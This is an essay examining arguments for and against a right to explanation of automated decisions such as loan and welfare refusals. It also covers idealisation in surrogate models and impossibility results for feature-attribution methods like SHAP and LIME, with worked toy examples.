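The free experts are the most distinctive part of the proposal. Vredenburgh describes a pilot scheme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices refusing them for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have called a caseworker to find out which signature or document was missing, but under the new system, a state senator said, "they don't have anyone to call." A caseworker can explain the notice and argue on the claimant's behalf. Because she sees many claimants, she may also notice a pattern of errors that no claimant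 could see alone.

This partly answers a criticism older than Vredenburgh's article. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) accept that individual rights can be useful but argue that privacy law has long placed too heavy a burden on ordinary people to exercise them. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people the illusion of a remedy, and they call for more attention to other tools, including impact assessments and agencies that act for users. A free advocate takes much of the burden off the individual but costs money every year, whereas a bank can write down its rules once.

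Language models might make the help cheaper, a possibility that *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* (Munch and Bjerring 2025) examines. Vredenburgh already allows for AI advisers in some cases. An AI adviser could easily make a bank's rules more readable and answer questions about them at any hour, but it couldn't make up for rules that misdescribe the bank's model, and its fluent answers might make the misdescription harder to notice.

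### Which procedures the right forbids

Some procedures may be so complex that any rule simple enough to understand is somewhat inaccurate. Vredenburgh doubts there are many such cases once experts are available, but she accepts that there will be some and offers a test for them.

| What is at stake | What the right requires |
|---|---|
| Little | Nothing, because the right doesn't apply |
| A serious harm, or something people are entitled to | No opaque procedure if people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules; a strong case for free human experts |
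| A serious benefit | An explanation, which may be fairly abstract; the expert may be an AI system |

She then asks how much informed self-advocacy matters for fairness in a given society. If poorer people can't get an education without borrowing, mistakes in loan decisions do more damage, and refused applicants should get more personalised explanations. If banks use several different scoring models, applicants have less need to understand any one model, since they can try elsewhere.

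The welfare claimant is the easier case. Her rent may depend on the payment, and the law says who is entitled to it. So the test forbids an opaque procedure that leaves her unable to work out how to qualify, even if it's more accurate on average than the caseworkers were. But she most needs to know which document is missing, and she can't learn that from a high-level rule such as "claimants must return every form". Vredenburgh says experts mostly need to know how the institution works in general, but here the expert has to open the claimant's file, which takes a few minutes. Giving a personalised explanation takes much less work when somebody has to look for a signature than when they have to disentangle the joint effect of hundreds of inputs to a network, so the dilemma is less severe here than it first appeared.

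The loan applicant's case is harder to classify. Vredenburgh says US law treats credit as an entitlement because it requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal. If credit is an entitlement, the bank may keep its network only if applicants can learn how to meet its criteria. Suppose the bank offers a surrogate scorecard that agrees with the network on 95% of applications. Out of 50,000 applicants, 2,500 would get the opposite decision from the scorecard's. Many of them will probably be close to the cutoff, where advice is most useful. The test doesn't settle whether 95% agreement is enough.

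If a loan is only a benefit, the bank has more freedom. Vredenburgh says equality of opportunity doesn't require applicants to reach any particular level of understanding, only that they be equally well placed. That alone would allow a bank to tell everyone equally little. She presumably wouldn't accept this, since she says the requirement mustn't become so weak that it undermines the right, and vague rules would favour applicants who can pay for advice. But whether the bank may use its network now depends on whether a loan is an "entitlement" or a "benefit", and it isn't obvious how to decide. A statute defines who is entitled to welfare, whereas the bank's own model largely determines who qualifies for a loan, which is what the applicant wants to dispute.

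### Other ways to protect the applicant

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is any such right in most cases. They distinguish several things that people might mean by it, and concentrate on three:

- a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision
- a right based on public reason, the idea that those who exercise power must justify it in terms that citizens can reasonably accept
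- a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions.

They argue that each of these is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

Vredenburgh's proposal is closest to the last of the three, with some elements of the first. The charges of being superfluous and of being second best are both objections to her second condition, that the protection be necessary. Her defence of that condition has a weak point, because Behm's case suggests that people with evidence but no expertise will fail to act, so perhaps they need a lawyer. Once everyone has a free expert, as Vredenburgh proposes, it's less clear why they also need an explanation. An expert who learns that an employer rejects people with low credit scores may already know that the scores are a poor guide to trustworthiness. A bank could also have a second officer automatically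 reconsider every refusal, without the applicant having to understand anything.

This objection is fairly strong for accountability. Vredenburgh answers a similar objection by saying that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether they should appeal, but automatic review would avoid that problem. The objection is weaker for agency, because neither a lawyer nor a second officer can help the applicant plan for next year unless somebody tells her what the bank looks for. It's also weaker for representation, because people can't say much about a rule they don't know. So if the right can be defended against this objection, it is mainly as a right to know the rules in advance, and less as a right to learn why one decision went wrong.

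Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right. It's hard to know how anyone would count these cases, since they will go unnoticed wherever institutions don't explain their decisions. A right also doesn't have to be useful often. Few people ever need a defence lawyer, but we think everyone should have a right to one because nobody knows beforehand who will need it. But a defence lawyer is needed only when a case arises, whereas explaining every decision costs something each time. The objection would be quite strong if explanations were expensive and revealed almost no unjustified decisions.

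They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. For example, a central bank might raise interest rates based on an economic model. Some borrowers would lose their homes as a result, yet few people think each of them would have a right to an explanation of the model. Vredenburgh can deny that she singles out automated decisions, since her argument covers every hierarchical institution that people can't avoid. She might add that a central bank sets a policy and doesn't judge individuals. But she also wants people to have a say in the rules, and to have that say they'd need to know the reasons for an interest-rate rise too. Her view is therefore consistent, but it implies a much broader right, which makes the cost condition harder to meet.

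Vredenburgh herself says explanations are sometimes not the best remedy. When there are very few ways to get something valuable, people become desperate for advice on how to satisfy the gatekeepers, and it may be better to create more ways to get it. If a town has one lender, for example, its residents might gain more from a second lender than from a detailed account of how the first one decides.

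Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose "justifiability" as a different substitute for opening up the model. They argue that an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why a decision is correct does more than transparency to help people who want to contest decisions or plan around them. This is close to what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, but there is an important difference. An applicant who suspects a mistake needs to know which rule the bank applied. An account of why refusing her was correct could be persuasive even if the bank had applied some other rule, or had applied the right one to the wrong file.

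### Whether a model has reasons to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees with Vredenburgh that the case for a right to explanation must be strong enough to justify the burden it imposes. Her doubts are mostly about whether anyone can provide what the right requires.

Taylor begins by claiming that we can at least partly explain an event by naming a difference-maker, a factor without which it wouldn't have happened, such as the rock I threw that broke a window. For an automated loan decision, a difference-maker might be the applicant's lack of a long loan history. Sometimes the applicant needs to know only this, since it tells her what to work on. But if she wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, she has to ask why loan history made a difference. A long history might indicate that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might just go along with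 being well off, in which case the bank is arguably favouring the rich. Taylor concludes that many of the purposes of a right to explanation require a reason explanation, which gives an agent's own motives for acting.

She raises three problems:

- Nobody can reliably find difference-makers in very complex systems. She regards this as an open empirical question, but adds that an explanation available only in principle would be no use to actual people.
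- A model may not be the kind of thing that has reasons. Asking it for them may be like asking a cloud why it rained on you.
- Institutions would have to submit to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, which would mean overhauling whole industries.

The first two suggest that explanations can't provide the protection that Vredenburgh's second condition requires, and the last concerns her third condition, tolerable cost.

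Vredenburgh has a good answer to the problem about reasons, because she asks for the reasons that count in favour of a rule, not for motives. People at the bank can state those reasons whether or not the model has any of its own. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) uses the same distinction to argue that effective explanations would need motivating reasons, which algorithms can't supply, while justifications need only normative reasons, which algorithms can supply. In those terms, Vredenburgh's normative explanations are justifications. This is a disagreement about labels, provided that the bank also has to state the rule it actually used.

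Explaining the decision in Taylor's mortgage example seems to require less than she suggests. Asking why loan history mattered raises two questions. The first is why loan history predicts repayment, which researchers could investigate by checking whether it still does among people of similar wealth. The second is why the bank allowed its model to use loan history, which somebody at the bank should know. Neither answer requires the model to have motives. Taylor expects companies to keep their reasons secret, and they often do, but the law can address that, and Vredenburgh says her argument gives us grounds to reconsider trade secret protection.

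A problem about honesty remains. The network learned to use loan history from the records because it improved the predictions, without anyone choosing it. The bank can always say afterwards that a long history shows responsibility, and it may believe this. But unless someone has done the research, the plausible reason the applicant receives may have nothing to do with why loan history improves the predictions. Vredenburgh acknowledges that causal explanations require "doing social science", and social science costs much more than running an explanation program.

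The problem of scrutiny also remains. Since Vredenburgh's right applies to human bureaucracies too, the overhaul would be even larger than Taylor describes. Taylor says that the difficulty of an overhaul is no objection if the moral case is strong enough, but it does mean that the moral case has to be stronger.

Taylor recommends looking at outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can act on that without knowing how it works. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel. The proposal suits a regulator well, but Taylor admits it's unclear how far outcomes can serve the other purposes, such as letting people pursue their own goals. They might help a little. For example, a bank could publish that it refused 80% of applicants with two missed payments and 35% of those with one. This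 would give our applicant a rough idea of where she stands, but she couldn't be sure that fixing the payments would be enough, because people with two missed payments may differ in other ways.

### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

The most direct attack on the cost condition comes from Cordasco and Véliz in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026. Véliz is also a critic of black boxes and co-wrote the criticism of computational reliabilism. They argue that an explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. These two qualities conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decision environments, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria and can't set them beforehand. They say the conflict occurs in human decisions and has a structural counterpart in AI.

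This might happen with people when, for example, a university department hires a historian. The committee may not know what it's looking for until it reads an application that makes the others seem dull. If it has to give reasons that any rejected candidate could check, it will be tempted to count publications and years of teaching, and may hire a worse historian. If it still relies on judgement and writes the reasons afterwards, they may be neither checkable nor quite true. A parking permit office doesn't have this problem, because the council has already decided that residents with one car qualify.

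Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring "thick" explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself justify a general right to explanation. Their argument hardly weakens the welfare claimant's case for an explanation, since the law states the criteria for her benefits. The loan applicant's case is intermediate, because the bank knows it wants repayment but uses machine learning because it doesn't know in advance which patterns predict it.

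Vredenburgh would say that the bank needn't give up any accuracy, because the complex model can make the decision while simpler rules explain it. Cordasco and Véliz's two requirements make this harder to defend. If the rules bind the bank, applicants can rely on them and check them, but the bank loses any accuracy the network added beyond the rules. If the rules only summarise the network, the bank keeps that accuracy, but some applicants will follow the rules and still be rejected. A summary that is nearly always right would avoid this problem, so how serious the problem is depends on how accurate summaries can be.

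Whether a right to explanation is too burdensome also depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses and how many of its mistakes are corrected on appeal. Suppose the bank's network wrongly refuses 800 creditworthy people a year and a readable scorecard wrongly refuses 1,000. If nobody can successfully challenge the network, the scorecard does equally well once 200 of the people it wrongly refuses use their explanations to get the decision overturned, assuming that no bad risks also win appeals. Buijsman argues that final decisions are what matter. If that is right, Cordasco and Véliz need to show that readable models lead to worse decisions even after appeals. If they showed this, Vredenburgh could still accept some loss of accuracy in decisions about entitlements, as her test already does when it forbids an accurate but opaque procedure. She would find it harder to defend the same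 loss in decisions about benefits, because people refused a loan they would have repaid have a complaint at least as serious as that of someone who didn't get a reason.

Cordasco and Véliz say organisations sometimes owe people thick explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Their view is therefore closer to Vredenburgh's than it seems, since she values self-advocacy largely because institutions can't be fair or legitimate without it. They disagree with her about whether this gives everyone a general claim to an explanation, or whether each kind of case requires a further reason.

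Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already tried to base a right to explanation on trust. We consent to a company's use of our data on the basis of some explanation of what it will do. But a company that uses machine learning can't foresee every way it will use the data, so our consent is incomplete. Kim and Routledge argue that a company helps to complete it by being ready to explain itself later. People whom the company has harmed can demand an explanation of what happened, and others can ask for an update on how the company has used their data. Kim and Routledge give the example of Jamie Hansson, who may have been wronged when she applied for an Apple credit card in 2019 and got a limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score.

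Kim and Routledge's right extends to targeted advertising, where Vredenburgh's would often not apply because the stakes are low. But they say it loses much of its basis wherever informed consent is unnecessary or an institution can justifiably do without it. A welfare claimant who must hand over her data or go without rent money may get little from this right. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) makes a proposal that might help her more. It argues that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it. If a welfare office can't tell whether its system took account of her irregular earnings, it may have failed in such a duty even if she never asks for an explanation.

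## Arguments that a simplified explanation can still be a good one

Vredenburgh would let the bank keep its network and explain refusals with simpler rules that approximate it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that any such explanation must be partly wrong. Babic and Cohen (2023) take up her argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Roughly, the argument is that if the simpler model gave the same answer as the network for every possible application, the bank could throw the network away and use the simpler model. The bank keeps the network because no model simple enough to read matches it on every application. So the two must disagree about some applications, and for those the simpler model gives a false account of what the network does.

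This argument is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it seems to. A simple model that is wrong about farmers with seasonal incomes may be right about a nurse on a salary, and the nurse asked only about her own loan. The simple model can also be wrong in a way the argument doesn't cover, by giving the same answer as the network for a different reason. Counting how often the two agree won't reveal this error.

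Babic and Cohen worry more about what the explanation does to the person who receives it. They call the usual explanation programs "insincere-by-design" because these programs produce a simple formula whose outputs resemble the network's, which is then presented as the reason for the decision. An applicant who wrongly thinks she knows why the bank refused her may spend a year fixing the wrong thing instead of continuing to ask.

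LIME shows how this can happen. To explain one decision, it makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and picks the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how far *g*'s answers are from the network's, π gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity. Babic and Cohen point out that none of these choices is mathematically required. Suppose the applicant's debts come to 38% of her income. The network deducts nothing for debt up to 40% and two points for each percentage point above that. If LIME uses only copies with debts between 36% and 40%, it finds that debt made no difference. If it gives equal weight to copies with debts between 28% and 48%, it fits a line that deducts about 0.7 points per percentage point and reports that debt counted against her, even though paying off her debts would not change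 her score.

Babic and Cohen conclude that institutions should consider using readable models and be open about any accuracy they lose, rather than pretend that an explanation program lets them avoid choosing between readability and accuracy.

### False models in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to an earlier version of this objection, in which Babic and Cohen and two co-authors said that such explanations produce only "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs it like this:

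1. The explaining model computes something different from the network.
2. It sometimes gives a different answer from the network.
3. A model that does both probably doesn't provide much understanding of the network.

Fleisher accepts that surrogate models work differently from networks and sometimes produce different outputs. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because many good scientific explanations have the same two defects.

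Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as tiny spheres that take up almost no space and never attract one another. No such molecules exist, but learning the law still helps a student understand why a tyre gets harder in hot weather. Fleisher also describes a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. In the model, bats always interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. None of this is true of real bats, but the model still shows how the food sharing could have evolved. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

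Fleisher acknowledges that a simple model can be merely wrong. He thinks a falsehood is more likely to be an idealisation if the model predicts well and the falsehood serves a purpose. It may make the model simple enough to follow, mark something as irrelevant, or remove other patterns so that the interesting one stands out. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which shows physicists that they can usually ignore it. LIME similarly greys out the unimportant parts of a photograph. In a well-known case, it showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

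This defence applies to neural networks only under three conditions. The surrogate model has to agree with the network on nearly all cases close to the one being explained. The inputs it names have to make a real difference to the network's output. And the recipient has to be able to use the explanation, for example to work out what would happen if one of those inputs changed. Fleisher adds that if an applicant is entitled to the moral reasons for a decision, the bank hasn't given them by saying "low income" when something else caused the refusal.

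The comparison is least convincing when an explanation marks something as irrelevant. Fleisher says a competent user will notice a flagrantly false value and see why the modeller put it there. Physicists can do this when a model sets the attraction between molecules to zero, because they already know that molecules attract each other. But when an explanation gives an applicant's postcode a weight of zero, the zero doesn't look false to her. She will think the network ignored her postcode, when it may only have mattered less than five other factors.

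Philosophers also disagree about what the falsehoods contribute. Some think the false parts of an idealisation only make it convenient, and all the understanding comes from the true parts. If they are right, a bank defending its explanation has to say what the explanation gets right, and it isn't enough to point out that physics contains falsehoods too.

### Explaining a network as people explain each other

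Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that everyday explanations, in terms of beliefs and aims, are often sufficient for automated decisions. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, it can explain that it wants to protect the local parks and believes the ban will do so. People accept this kind of explanation without asking for scans of the councillors' brains.

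Zerilli relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, attribute to it the beliefs and aims that would make sense, and try to predict what it does. If you assume that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules, you can narrow its next move down to a handful. Tracing the electrons could give a better prediction, but it would take far too long. Zerilli claims only that something in a machine can play the same role in an explanation as a belief, not that machines literally have beliefs.

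The aim of a network that rates prisoners up for parole is trivial, since it only assigns risk scores. Its "beliefs" are the generalisations it picked up in training. One might be that a prisoner is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. Someone who knows this can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 won't count as high-risk under that rule. Zerilli thinks a brief explanation that predicts the system's behaviour often contains enough for someone who knows something about parole to judge whether a decision was justified. Similarly, anyone can see that snow is a bad reason for the wolf network to call an animal a wolf, without knowing which units detected the snow.

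An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Zerilli imagines a risk model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race in most data sets, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores well. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reflects a real correlation. An auditor would want to know about that correlation, but the explanation would be less useful to a prisoner in an appeal, because the parole board could truthfully answer that the model didn't use his race.

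Zerilli also accepts that the usual methods will probably fail when many inputs contribute about equally, because a list of inputs long enough to predict well would be too long to read. He holds that an explanation of a machine should predict at least as well as the explanations that human decision-makers give. But he grants that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully human explanations reflect people's real motives, so a regulator couldn't use this comparison to set a pass mark.

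He thinks we can at least take a network's reasons at face value, since it isn't sophisticated enough to have hidden motives. The network does lack hidden motives, but a separate program produces the explanation, and the bank chooses that program and its settings.

### How much detail is enough

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, argue that nobody can say how explainable a system is without saying to whom and for what. In their example, a man says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because he now needs to repair it and never knew how. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that a given purpose requires. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in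 explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise define understanding in terms of what people can do.

An explanation's purpose need not be one the audience has in mind. Applicants who are refused may want only reassurance, but a legislator can decide that they should be able to contest the refusal, and then the explanation has to give them what they need to do so. The definition doesn't specify which purposes matter, but Nyrup and Robinson think it helps people who disagree about explanations notice that they really disagree about purposes.

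Nyrup and Robinson consider the objection that their account makes almost anything a good explanation. If the only purpose of an explanation is to help a coma patient's relatives tell a coherent story about his illness, and the relatives believe in astrology, then facts about the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that a doctor who aimed at nothing else could be accused of paternalism and manipulation. This seems a fair reply, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend almost entirely on its purpose, so a bank that could define that purpose as "customer satisfaction" could easily provide good explanations.

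Their view also shows why a short explanation isn't necessarily a good one. They imagine a system that predicts traffic jams from camera images using a very simple rule: activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam at one junction more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule is short but means nothing to anyone. If they show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why the rule works and guess when roadworks will upset it. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the rule refers to but has no idea why it works. In this last case she lacks knowledge about traffic, which no amount of information about the system would supply.

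### Telling an idealisation from a deception

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification later had to be dropped. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares this model with the gas law. Both contain deliberate falsehoods, but the gas law distorts something that makes almost no difference to what it explains, while the nitrogen model distorted something that affected who got the blame.

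Sullivan recommends asking what an explanation is for, whether the type of simplification suits that purpose, whether the explanation passes a suitable test, and whether the way the bank presents it will mislead people. If the aim is to isolate what made a difference, as in the gas law, she suggests several possible tests:

- The explanation gives the same answer as the network for every input, or g(x) = f(x) for all x.
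- The network's decision stays the same if you remove any combination of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of inputs and Y is any such combination, then f(X − Y) = f(X).
- One of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

If Rudin is right, no useful surrogate will match the network everywhere. Sullivan thinks that even a complete match wouldn't be enough for most purposes, because it doesn't show whether the explanation names the right inputs. A tester can check this, even for a single decision, by removing the inputs that are supposedly irrelevant. This would catch the risk explanation that cites race, since the model's inputs would include age and criminal history, and removing them would change the score. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied exactly this test. It is also difficult to carry out, because an application with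 no income on it isn't a real application. The tester has to fill in some figure, and the result may depend on which one they choose.

Sullivan thinks even an 80% threshold may be too low when people want to know the actual cause of a decision. An engineer looking for faults might accept less certainty. She concludes that LIME and SHAP, both popular feature attribution methods, are at considerable risk of distorting things that matter, partly because researchers have shown that they can be manipulated to hide the most important input.

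Even a true counterfactual explanation can leave out the most important factor. A bank can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt, and it can run its neural network to confirm this. But there are usually many such truths, and somebody has to choose among them. If her race made the biggest difference, a program that looks for practical advice will leave it out because she can't change it, and she will never learn of the discrimination.

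Sullivan would allow the bank to leave out the main reason for refusing an applicant if it presents its statement as advice and makes clear that it isn't explaining the refusal. That would be honest, but if the bank owes her a reason, it still wouldn't have given one. The advice also has to be right about how following it would change her finances, not just about how the network works. If she pays off the debt from her savings, and the network also uses savings as an input, she may be no better off.

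Sullivan suggests that using several explanation methods together might help, since one can expose what another hides. But there is no agreed rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and several at once may only confuse people. She thinks the approach may best suit engineers who audit a model.

### Known and unknown limits

Physicists know where the ideal gas law stops working. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24.6-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmospheres, and the more accurate van der Waals equation gives a figure less than half a percent lower. When the gas is compressed into half a litre at the same temperature, the law gives 49 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives about 39. Anyone with a pressure gauge can tell which case applies and use the van der Waals equation when the pressure is high.

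No comparable theory covers a simplified account of a loan network. In the example above, the account went wrong because the network's treatment of debt changed at 40%. A real network may have many such changes where nobody would think to look, and an applicant has no way of knowing that she is near one.

Unlike physicists, developers can run the network on a million invented applications and see where the explanation fails, which makes the analogy more defensible than it first appears. But an overall error rate doesn't show where the explanation stops being reliable. Like the AI surgeon's average cure rate, an accuracy of 95% can hide a group, such as self-employed applicants, for whom the explanation is often wrong.

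The gas law covers many gases with one equation, so people have had many chances to find its faults, whereas LIME produces a new explanation for each decision. Sullivan observes that idealisations in science often give up particular details to describe something general, while methods like LIME distort the network's general behaviour to capture one particular case. She thinks this might be a new kind of idealisation, in which case it would need its own justification. A bank also has a stake in how its network appears, unlike a physicist describing a gas, and might choose whichever explanation settings make the network look fair. Critics call this fairwashing.

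### A patient who has not regained consciousness

Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. Researchers built it using data from a military hospital in Beijing. It correctly predicted the outcome for 88% of patients in a separate set, some of whom were from another hospital. Eight patients in that set regained consciousness although their doctors had scored them below the level at which a family may legally withdraw life support. The model had predicted that seven of them would.

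The model is a weighted sum of nine inputs, including age, the cause of the injury and several measures of brain activity. Anyone can read it, and Nyrup and Robinson think it is explainable enough for neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research, but not fully explainable to a hospital deciding whether to use it on a different population. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can affect one of the brain networks it relies on, and nobody knows whether the weights would still be right where these are more common. If the model and a blood test both suggest recovery, a doctor at the bedside can't tell how much the test adds, because both may be picking up the same brain activity.

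Suppose the hospital replaces this model with a deep network that reads the whole scan. The network predicts that a patient won't wake, and a surrogate model gives weak communication between two brain regions as the main reason.

The hospital first has to state what this explanation is for, such as helping the doctor decide how much weight to give the prediction. The explanation can't also show that strengthening the connection would wake the patient, because it describes what the network responds to, not what causes recovery.

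The developers then have to say which patients the explanation covers. If they tested it only on people scanned within three months of an injury, it shouldn't appear for someone scanned after a year. It also shouldn't appear for patients on antidepressants if nobody has checked whether it holds for them.

Within that range, they have to check the explanation against the network. They could alter the scans so that the two regions communicate more strongly, and see whether the prediction improves as the explanation implies. They could also alter the regions left out of the explanation, and see whether the prediction stays the same. If it does for 80% of similar patients, that may satisfy a researcher looking for ideas. It probably shouldn't satisfy a doctor advising a family about life support, because for one patient in five the prediction would depend on something missing from the explanation.

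## Mathematical results on what explanation methods can guarantee

Altering a patient's scans tests one explanation of one network. Mathematicians have tried to prove what an explanation method can or can't do for every model of a certain kind. Each of their theorems depends on assumptions about the method, the models and the question the explanation is supposed to answer. This includes the theorems that sound like the critics' claim that nobody can explain a complex model. The effect of these assumptions is easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

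### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank considers only whether an applicant has a steady income and whether she has a long credit history. Its model gives 40 points to someone with neither, 60 to someone with income only, 50 to someone with history only and 90 to someone with both. The bank lends at 60 or above, so it refuses an applicant with neither.

To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank runs the model on altered copies of her application. A long history alone would have left her score at 50, but a steady income alone would have raised it to 60. So the bank can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a steady income.

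A feature attribution instead divides up the gap between her score and a reference score. Compared with an applicant who has both, she is 50 points behind. How much of this is due to income depends on the order in which we take things away. If the other applicant loses her income first, her score drops from 90 to 50, a loss of 40. If she loses her history first, she is already down to 60, and losing her income costs only another 20. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, is the average over all orders:

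- Income: (−40 − 20) / 2 = −30
- History: (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20

The two add up to the whole gap of −50. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here v(S) is the score after we switch the inputs in S from the reference applicant's values to our applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

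The scores depend on the reference case. Compared with someone who has a steady income and no history, the same applicant gets −20 for income and 0 for history, because neither has a history. Many versions of SHAP average over a set of reference cases, but someone still has to choose the set.

Now suppose the model gives 55 points for income only and 45 for history only. The attributions are the same as before, (−45 − 15) / 2 = −30 for income and (−35 − 5) / 2 = −20 for history, but no single change is enough any more. An applicant who reads "income: −30" and finds a steady job will score 55, and the bank will refuse her again.

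The two middle scores affect the attributions only through the difference between them, so any pair that is 10 points apart gives the same result:

| Income only | History only | Attributions | What she needs in order to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | −30, −20 | Income |
| 55 | 45 | −30, −20 | Both |
| 80 | 70 | −30, −20 | Either |
| 35 | 25 | −30, −20 | Both, and either one alone lowers her score |

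The last row describes an odd bank, but nobody could tell that from the attributions. The bank could avoid the problem by publishing its four scores, but with 30 yes-or-no inputs there would be more than a billion scores to publish.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of failure is general. They imagine someone who wants to know how a model's output changes when one input moves a certain distance from its current value, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. She has to choose between the two answers using only the attribution.

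The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the gap from the reference, as −30 and −20 add up to −50. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's attribution depends only on that input's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

The result assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that at least some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must also include models that behave each way within that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

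Under these assumptions, every way of reading the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose someone uses an attribution to check for models in which a higher income lowers the score. Sensitivity is her chance of recognising such a model, and specificity is her chance of not raising a false alarm about a model of the other kind, each measured on the model she is most likely to get wrong. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, she gets 0.5 for both. The attribution can't guarantee her a better trade-off between the two than random guessing does.

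The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away, between her and the reference cases, until the attribution equals any number chosen in advance. So a model in which income helps her and a model in which it hurts her can give income the same attribution. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the toy model, which has yes-or-no inputs, but the rows of the table differ in much the same way.

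Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The toy model shows why this doesn't follow. If the bank gives 80 points to an applicant with only an income and 30 to one with only a long history, the attribution for history is (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0. Yet a long history lowers the score by ten points for someone without an income and raises it by ten for someone with one.

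This result concerns what the attribution guarantees when we know nothing else about the model. It doesn't show how often the networks that banks train have such awkward shapes, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP performed about as well as guessing in most of their tests on real data.

Several things escape the theorem. If the model is a plain weighted sum, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the applicant asks only about a very small change, the slope of the model at her own position gives a reliable answer. She can also have someone run the model with the input changed, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how well this works for detecting whether a model responds to an input at all. If the tester tries n random values within a distance δ, her chance of noticing a response of size ε is

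1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For a 1% response to changes of up to 5%, with L equal to 1, five runs give a chance of 92%, and there are no false alarms. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The tester also has to know L. Without a limit on how sharply the output can change, a narrow spike could always sit between two of the values she tried.

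### Two networks that disagree about what matters

Another problem arises when two inputs carry nearly the same information, as income and rent often do. A bank that trains its network twice might get two equally accurate networks, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and rent first for the other, so it isn't stable. Keeping the same ranking for both would make it wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid both problems by ranking the two inputs as tied, but then the ranking is incomplete.

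The core of the proof is four lines long, and a proof-checking program has verified it, which rules out a logical error. The check doesn't establish whether a bank's own data allow two such networks.

A refused applicant might reply that only one network refused her, so she wants to know about that one. This is a good reply if she wants to contest the decision. If she plans to reapply, she should care about the other network too, because the bank may have retrained its model by then.

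### Explanations that are shorter than the model

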